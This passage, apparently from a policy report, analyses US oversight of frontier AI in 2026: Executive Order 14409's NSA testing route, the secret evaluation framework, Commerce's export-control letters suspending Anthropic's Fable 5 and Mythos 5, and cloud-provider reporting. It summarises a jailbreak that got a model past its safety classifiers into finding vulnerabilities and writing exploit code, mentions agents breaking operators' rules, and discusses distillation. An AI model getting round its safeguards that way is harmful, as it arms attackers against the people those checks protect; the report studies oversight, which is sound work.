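The Associated Press also found that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and without published results it would be hard to tell.

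### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had gone as far as inviting AI executives to the signing, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported. The order created a second route for testing unreleased models, with intelligence and security agencies in charge. Section 3 of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works roughly as follows:

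1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
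4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can, for instance, find and fix weaknesses in power grids or banks.

The 30 days in the third step are counted back from when any other trusted partner first gets the model, not from its public release. A developer may then keep the model with its partners for weeks or months, so the government gets the model early. But a company that skips the partner stage could read the order as giving it less to do.

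The May draft allowed up to 90 days' access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a lobbying firm. BGR also notes that the draft left the Secretary of Commerce out of the consultation. The signed order includes the secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, but Commerce only advises. Section 3 doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI had the testing agreements and the most experience of using them.

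The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or government clearance for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have, so BIS didn't contradict the order when it sent Anthropic its export-control letters later that month.

An executive order can't provide money, so this one applies only as far as Congress has funded the agencies. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer couldn't sue for breach of the order if the NSA kept its model for 40 days or wrongly classed it as dangerous.

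### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they finished on time and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

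The next day the White House went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to show it to anyone else. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

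People briefed on the meetings leaked some of the framework's contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed-source models (which customers can use but not download) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, it limits employees' access to the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs.

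The framework excludes open models, possibly to win industry support or to avoid a dispute about free speech. But testing before release is most useful for models that the developer can't withdraw. If the NSA finds a serious danger in a closed model a week after release, the developer can restrict access to it, but a developer can't recall copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded.

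The secrecy also makes the framework harder to join. Industry sources in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) worried that companies that weren't at the briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. The companies at the briefing were already the government's main contacts, so the framework is least likely to reach newcomers, which BIS's surveys could also miss.

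The White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency was talking extensively with leading developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We want access to all the models," and reports that he wouldn't say which companies were taking part.

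By early September the dispute had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) covered in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The article also covered criticism of the framework from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

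Since then the government has published advice but apparently no results from tests under the order. In October CAISI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They cover AI agents that break their operators' rules, and recommend notifying the government and confirming containment before an agent resumes work. These are sensible steps for companies, but they don't show officials what a company's models can do.

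The administration has also worked on a separate voluntary accord, under which companies mainly police themselves. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Can a company refuse?

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to how quickly it started. CAISI was testing models within months of its first agreements, whereas BIS never finished its quarterly reporting rule. Ball and Frazier suggested testing models for two or three weeks before general release. CAISI would pass any serious finding to CISA, which could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others protect their systems. CISA's director would first have to find that a significant incident was likely to happen imminently, which could be hard to show for a model nobody outside the company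 had used.

They thought companies would agree to testing because refusing would be worse for them. If a developer refused a test and its model was then linked to a major attack, it would face terrible press and probably stricter rules. This argument works best for large companies with reputations to protect. It also depends on companies trusting CISA and CAISI to keep their secrets.

The UK's experience shows that companies can also end access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports from September that the two companies wouldn't let the UK institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The UK institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and had tested Mythos months earlier, so money and a good record don't guarantee access. A US agency has more influence over US companies, but it couldn't force them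 to keep providing access.

A company can also partly withdraw. It might submit a model late, leaving a week for tests that need a month, or submit an early version and keep improving it. CAISI could ask for a certified copy of the final model and a minimum number of days to test it, though the company would have to agree to both. By contrast, a company that gives incomplete answers under section 705 risks contempt of court.

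Critics on the other side doubt that the programme is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, pointed out that a developer chooses whether to hand over its model but not whether the NSA labels it. "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest," he wrote, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). He is clearly right about released models, which the NSA can test as any other customer could. Labelling an unreleased model that the developer had not shared would be much harder.

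Companies might also join because they are afraid not to. A law firm writing on Mondaq suggested that participation could become compulsory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this after the Pentagon's threat in February and the export letters in June. This pressure may give the government more models to test, but it can also make companies more careful about what they tell the testers.

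Making the tests mandatory would remove the need for developers' agreement, and OpenAI called for this in June 2026. A developer that already submits its models has an interest in making its rivals do the same, but the idea still has merit. Under a voluntary system, the most careful companies take on the burden of testing, while a reckless one can release its model first. The president probably can't impose mandatory tests alone, however. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review the "legal ceiling" without Congress.

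### Who gets early access

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried about favouritism. This seems most likely when the government helps choose trusted partners. A model that finds security flaws is very valuable to a bank or a software company, especially if its competitors have to wait. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners, so officials could, without breaking any rule, reward a company that had pleased the White House. It was also unclear in August whether foreign governments could be partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

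A developer could also favour its own customers. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations in April, before the order existed, and expanded this to about 200 on 2 June. When access is limited, somebody has to choose who gets it, and officials may know better than a company which water utilities are most at risk. But outsiders cannot check either party's reasons for its choices.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a remedy in October. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for choosing partners based on what they do. The government could keep the list of partners confidential, and a rejected hospital could still see which condition it had failed to meet.

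The federation's other proposal is for the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The NSA helps set the threshold and then decides which models pass it, so if the benchmark is badly designed, no expert outside government is in a position to notice. The research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term research for the government. Several already work with the NSA and have secure facilities and cleared staff. The agencies would still make the final decision.

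These centres would be independent of the developers, because their contracts limit outside work, but less independent of the government, which pays them. An assessor could catch a technical mistake in the benchmark but might hesitate to tell the government, its main customer, that the whole approach was wrong. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money. If the assessors worked alongside the NSA during the 30 days, they would not have to add to the delay.

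Testers can publish a benchmark's results while keeping its questions secret. The company Scale AI developed a chemistry test, DualChem, with CAISI and kept its questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* still reports that the test has 600 questions, that Scale tried it on roughly 30 models, and that the best were about 67 percent accurate. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have harmful uses. The NSA could publish similar summary figures for cyber tests, perhaps after a delay, without revealing the tasks.

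### What a 30-day wait costs

A delayed release could cost a company much more than the staff time that testing takes. Anthropic's two refusals in September suggest that it had new models ready only weeks apart. A company that releases one model a month would fall about one release behind by waiting 30 days.

It wouldn't release fewer models, because it could submit the next one while working on another. But each would reach customers 30 days later. As an illustration, take a developer with revenue of $5 billion a month whose new model would raise that by 5 percent:

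$5 billion × 0.05 = $250 million for each 30 days of delay

The access periods under discussion in May and June would then cost the following, if the developer could have released the model on the first day:

| Access period | Extra revenue delayed or lost | Releases behind, at one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (some in industry) | $117 million | About half |
| 30 days (signed order) | $250 million | 1 |
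| 90 days (May draft) | $750 million | 3 |

The 30-day figure is more than 800 times the roughly $289,000 a year in staff time that BIS's quarterly rule would have cost all companies combined. The 5 percent is a guess, and a minor update might add almost nothing. But even if the real figure were a tenth as high, delay would probably be the largest part of regulatory friction for most major releases.

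Several things would limit what a developer loses by waiting. The review lasts at most thirty days, and the developer can use that time to run its own safety tests and prepare the launch. The order also covers only models above the cyber threshold, and developers already hold some of these back by choice. Anthropic, for example, had kept Mythos from the general public for about two months when it expanded access in June. If every developer waited equally long, none would lose customers to a rival during the review. In a voluntary programme some might not, which is perhaps the best commercial argument for OpenAI's position.

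The wait could disrupt a developer's work more than the table suggests. If the reported limits on employees' access apply to the developer's staff as well as the government's, researchers who already rely on the new model could lose their best tool for up to a month. A company might then prefer to skip the review, or to submit the model only after its researchers had finished with it, in which case the NSA would get a finished model to test but learn nothing about the months in which the company had used it internally.

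## The export-control letters to Anthropic in June 2026

Voluntary testing gives officials no power to stop a release. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used export controls to do so. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce needed no new law and very little staff time to impose them, but it was trying to restrict the models rather than learn about them. Most of what it learned came from the negotiations afterwards.

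### From the warning to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests for help with hacking.

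Within three days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, would not confirm or deny this at a House hearing in July, according to S&P Global (2026).

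Accounts of the next step differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's two public statements don't mention a request. There may well have been one, since Anthropic considered the finding minor and would have seen little reason to withdraw a product over it.

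The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes its main instruction. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who isn't a US citizen or permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's staff.

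The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, which would have made the deadline 6:51 p.m. Anthropic says only that the order took effect immediately, and the quoted passage contains no deadline, though an official could have given one separately. HSF Kramer also calls the letter a cease-and-desist directive, but Lutnick imposed a licence requirement, which allowed Anthropic to ask for permission.

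That made little difference on the first evening. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide and left its other models running.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026) that Lutnick had mentioned possible use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. These accounts are compatible, because Lutnick could name a type of risk without giving any evidence for it.

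### The second letter and the end of the controls

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's annex. According to Tech Policy Press, the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The newsletter The State of AI, citing Reuters, reports that there were more than 100 organisations.

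For four days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed off for everyone. There was some logic to this, because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could open an account for Fable 5.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) rounds the 18 days down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while S&P Global describes the restriction as only partially reversed. According to Anthropic's more precise account, the legal controls had ended, but the company was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

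Anthropic had also added a new classifier to its product. It trained the classifier with the government and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter is faster than adding a product to the Commerce Control List or changing the regulations. The process is roughly this:

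1. BIS decides that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk, such as diversion to a foreign military.
2. It privately informs the company that those exports now need a licence.
3. The company must stop them at once unless it gets a licence.
4. BIS can narrow or withdraw the requirement with another letter.

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, don't have to sign off on these letters. BIS had mostly used the letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the letters usually concern specific customers and often come before a public rule. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

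A company has good reason to comply with an export-control letter before contesting it, because wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, compared with one year and $10,000 for refusing a demand under section 705.

### The two legal grounds

The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two grounds in the first letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Congress listed informing a person that they need a licence as an example of an interim control, which supports the use of a letter.

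However, section 4817(b)(1) applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process before it imposed export controls on the two models. Their 12 questions, dated 18 June, are in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

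Kessler later confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review, and said it didn't need to. Government lawyers could cite a 2018 consultation in which BIS listed AI as a possible emerging technology, but this is weak support for controlling two named models. The consultation covered the whole field and took place more than seven years before the letter.

The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, fits an is-informed letter better. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that worry. But Lutnick applied the requirement to a Canadian lawyer as well as a Chinese intelligence officer, which this ground does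 not easily justify.

The government could argue that it had no narrower option, because a Chinese officer can open an account through a third country and Anthropic couldn't verify which customers were Canadian. This might justify a broad restriction on Fable 5's customers, but it is much less convincing for Anthropic's employees, whose nationality the company knew, or for Glasswing partners it had chosen. Lutnick exempted many of these people on 26 June and could probably have done so from the start.

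### Whether a hosted model is an item, and access an export

Both grounds depend on Anthropic exporting something. BIS's rules apply to "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. A model's weights are the easiest part to fit into this definition, since anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. But Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves. Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

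"Technology" in the regulations means information required to develop, produce or use another item. The definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so the word could not have been meant to cover chatbots. Lutnick also didn't identify the item that Fable 5 would supposedly help someone develop or use.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might qualify for the exception for published software because Fable was so widely available. That seems doubtful, because millions of people could send Fable questions but Anthropic never gave the public a copy.

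The government has a harder time showing that access is an export. A Fable user types a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. It added in 2016 that merely potential access to technology doesn't count as a release.

BIS also seems to have thought that it needed more power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House passed that bill in January 2026. BIS claimed more power over remote access to advanced chips in a November 2026 rule, but that was five months after the letters to Anthropic.

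Commerce could reply that enough access to a model amounts to taking the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of this practice, called distillation.

*Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Someone can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work, but showing it to a foreign national in the United States isn't a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic with foreign users inside the country but less with those abroad, because sending object code overseas is still an export.

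Rozenshtein considers a different theory, that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology. For example, if Fable wrote a working program for attacking a power grid, sending that program to someone in Moscow could plausibly be an export. Under this theory, Commerce could control dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off all access, it would also have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't stop them. Lutnick's letter doesn't fit this theory well because it named the models and didn't specify any kind of answer.

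| What a foreign person receives | Is it a controlled item? | Is giving it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights, sent abroad | Probably can be | Yes |
| Access to the weights as an employee in the US | Probably can be | Probably, as a deemed export |
| An answer containing controlled technical information | Yes | Probably |
| Ordinary use of the hosted model | Doubtful | Doubtful |

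Commerce's legal case was therefore strongest against Anthropic's own researchers and weakest against Fable's customers, who seem to have been the main concern. Rozenshtein also pointed out that denying foreign staff access to the weights could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

### The control on model weights

In June 2026, BIS had a published control on model weights, but it wasn't one of the two grounds Mayer Brown found in the letter. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips. The control was listed on the Commerce Control List under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 and covered only the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

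The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May, according to GAO. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule. Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, but it remained in the regulations. BIS sent a final rule on the subject to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

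The formal rescission of the rule took effect only on 19 November 2026, though *Harvard Law Review* says BIS rescinded it in May 2025 and Rozenshtein says Trump did so immediately on returning to office. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed ECCN 4E091 along with the rest of the rule.

Commerce could therefore have announced in June that it would start enforcing ECCN 4E091, which defined the controlled item and set a threshold that applied to every developer. Doing so would have embarrassed the administration, which had attacked the rule as a burden on innovation. It also wouldn't have stopped anyone from using Fable 5, because customers never receive the weights.

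Since November, the Commerce Control List has had no entry for model weights. BIS would need a new rule, or another letter, to control them again. Mayer Brown suggests ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control but hasn't yet classified. BIS could publish technical thresholds there to tell all developers what worries it. But a public threshold might encourage a company to stay just below it, as the 10^26-operation threshold in the 2024 reporting rule could have.

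### What a licence would tell BIS

An is-informed letter doesn't require the company to report anything. If the company applies for a licence, BIS learns about the proposed export, but not about the next training run or the results of all the company's safety tests.

BIS learns more about people when the export is to a foreign employee. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, each application for this kind of export, called a deemed export, covers one person and includes a CV, which the government checks for signs that the person might pass the technology on. The employee can't do the controlled work until BIS grants the licence. BIS can require a technology control plan as a condition of approval. The plan sets out the company's rules on who may see which technology, and normally covers management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training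 and self-evaluation.

For a frontier developer, the most informative condition would probably be a requirement to keep logs. In most industries a company logs who opened which file. An AI model can produce sensitive information on request, so Just Security recommends logging what employees ask internal models and what they get back. Exporters already have to keep records of their transactions for five years and let BIS inspect them. BIS could write further conditions into a licence, for example:

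- a report within a few days if someone gets round the model's safeguards;
- notice before the company gives licensed staff a more capable version;
- a list, updated every six months, of everyone who can reach the weights;
- samples of the logs when an official asks for them.

These licence conditions would let BIS learn about models the public has never seen, which is unusual for export controls. But they would apply only to what the licence covers. Unless they concerned the weights or clearly controlled information, they would also rest on the same disputed legal theory as the letter.

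Commerce never tested this approach with Anthropic. It ended the case by removing the licence requirement, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention an application. What the government got instead was the negotiations. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report and evidence with officials, and CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
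- assign its own technical staff to work with government testers;
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- share its reports on threats before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research.

Officials would learn more from these promises than from a licence application, especially because the promises cover future models. Unlike licence conditions, they aren't binding, and Commerce has no published schedule for checking whether Anthropic keeps them.

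If Commerce had mainly wanted information, section 705 would have been a better tool. It was in force in June, and BIS could have sent Anthropic and Amazon subpoenas for the jailbreak report and Anthropic's own safeguard tests. Questions to two companies about a specific incident would probably not have triggered the Paperwork Reduction Act. The letter had an advantage only if officials believed Fable was too dangerous to leave running while they waited for answers.

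### What the letters cost

Commerce spent very little. Suppose ten officials worked on nothing else for the 11 working days between the first letter and the end of the controls:

10 officials × 11 days × 8 hours = 880 hours

That is about half of one official's working year. The actual figure could easily be lower or higher, but it is small compared with the effect on Anthropic. By comparison, BIS was asking Congress for $301 million to spend on enforcement, up from $122 million.

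A letter takes little staff time only while nobody applies for a licence. If a developer had 300 foreign researchers who each needed one, and BIS spent ten hours on each application, the work would take 3,000 hours, or nearly two full-time posts. Five such developers would occupy more than eight officials. BIS couldn't conceivably license Fable's users this way, because Anthropic had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people".

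Anthropic hasn't published what the shutdown cost it. The developer imagined earlier, with revenue of $5 billion a month and a new model that adds 5 percent, would lose:

$250 million × 18 ÷ 30 = $150 million

Withdrawing a product probably hurts a developer more than delaying its release, because customers already depend on it. The shutdown also came weeks after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

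Customers in finance, healthcare and infrastructure lost the models overnight, according to *The State of AI*. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Google and Zoom, asked the government to restore access. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they complained that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". Their objection is serious if attackers had other models that could find the same flaws. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology.

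Foreign staff at Anthropic lost access for two weeks, until the second letter exempted them. Recruitment may suffer in the longer term. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rules don't treat as foreign persons, but a researcher choosing between countries might still hesitate to take a job that a single letter could interrupt.

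Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can use this information to block only foreign users, a future letter would do less damage in the United States, but some of the burden would fall on every user who has to prove their nationality.

### The government's case for acting quickly

Officials believed they were dealing with a dangerous product already on sale. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. If he was right, waiting several months for a public rule would have been absurd, and publishing the details might have shown attackers what to do. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems.

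Kessler also denied that Commerce had simply reacted to a complaint. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI, not BIS, does such assessments.

The letter may also have strengthened the voluntary programme. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its next models to a small group of partners. The threat of a letter could therefore let officials examine more models without BIS sending one.

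The episode could also discourage a developer's partners from reporting flaws. Amazon's researchers found one, the government heard about it, and Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested, lost its best products for 18 days. A rival, however, would have a new reason to report every flaw it could find.

### Notice, evidence and review

Critics objected most to how Commerce reached its decision. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an article in the magazine Transformer, calls export controls the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

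The evidence is still one-sided because the government hasn't published its own. Anthropic used other models to rerun the tasks in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could reproduce the single exploit. If those results are right, removing Fable took very little capability away from attackers.

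They don't quite settle the matter, since a skilled attacker might have pushed the technique further than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. It also says CAISI's researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were both "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why Commerce had to ban the model, although CAISI may have reached this view only after the letter.

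The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, went further, writing that the government had "reviewed and cleared" the model before launch, then had it disabled within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. Anthropic claims only that it worked with the US government and others to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. That shows the government had a chance to find the flaw, but not that it approved the release.

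The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that every model has flaws that need patching. Officials therefore need a way to tell a minor flaw from an emergency. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The companies have an interest in a scale that scores most flaws as minor. CAISI could test the scale on past jailbreaks before officials rely on it.

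Commerce could have followed a fairer procedure and still acted almost as quickly. It could have given Anthropic written evidence under a secrecy agreement, exempted the staff needed to fix the flaw, and set the letter to expire after, say, ten days unless CAISI confirmed the danger. If CAISI had then found that older models could do the same things, the ban would have ended a week earlier.

Members of both parties raised similar concerns with Kessler. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at BIS's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

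Companies can get limited help from the courts. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual federal law on notice, comment and judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A challenge would also have to succeed quickly to be of much use, because a company's newest model may be out of date within months.

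One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded the export-control statute. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

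Once Commerce lifted the controls a week later, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce might impose such controls again.

The House members had asked whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other AI developers, or planned to. No later letter to a frontier developer is publicly known, but BIS sends them privately. Anthropic's became public mainly because the company had to explain why its models were no longer available. A developer that received a letter before a release could delay the launch without disclosing the letter.

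## Reports from chip sellers, data centres and cloud providers

Commerce used export controls directly on a developer in its letters to Anthropic. BIS also applies them to the companies that supply developers, and those suppliers have to keep records and file reports. A frontier developer needs a huge number of chips to train a model. It buys them, often from Nvidia, or rents time on them from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. An agency could learn a good deal about training by asking the suppliers.

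There are few large suppliers, and their billing records already show what they delivered, where, and who rented which machines for how long. Getting information from suppliers takes up none of a developer's research time, and the developer's lawyers don't word the answers. Suppliers can also tell an agency about companies it has never heard of, which the 2024 survey couldn't do. Banks have long done something similar by checking who their customers are ("know your customer") and reporting suspicious payments to the government.

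The main weakness of these reports is that suppliers know what they sold but often don't know how the customer used it. Some suppliers are also developers. Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains its own models in them, so supplier reports about Google would largely come from Google itself.

Commerce has tried to use suppliers in this way at least twice, with a 2024 proposal for cloud providers and a November 2026 rule on chips. Both targeted foreign users of American computing power.

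### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

On 29 January 2024, three days after BIS sent out its AI survey, Commerce proposed a rule for US companies that rent out computing power. Its legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The emergency in this case was foreign hacking. Hackers were renting American servers to hide their location, so in January 2021 President Trump told Commerce to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report on foreign customers who trained large AI models.

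Under the proposal, a provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, contact information and internet addresses. It would also have had to check the customer's identity and certify its procedures to Commerce every year. Its foreign resellers would have needed similar procedures.

A provider would also have had 15 days to report a transaction once it knew that a foreign customer could use it to train a large model with abilities useful for hacking. The report would have identified the customer and covered:

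- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- its expected start and end dates;
- the type of chip;
- the customer's security practices.

Commerce would have learned roughly what BIS later wanted developers to report about their training runs, except for the results of safety tests. But providers would often have struggled to fill in the form, because the customer normally controls the software. A provider can see that a customer has kept 20,000 chips busy for three months, but it may have to ask whether the customer is training a model and rely on an honest answer.

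Most of the cost would have come from the identity checks. For example, a provider with 100,000 foreign accounts that spent five minutes checking each one would need about 8,300 hours. Perhaps only a handful of those customers could afford to train a large model. Honest customers might also have moved to a foreign cloud provider that asked fewer questions.

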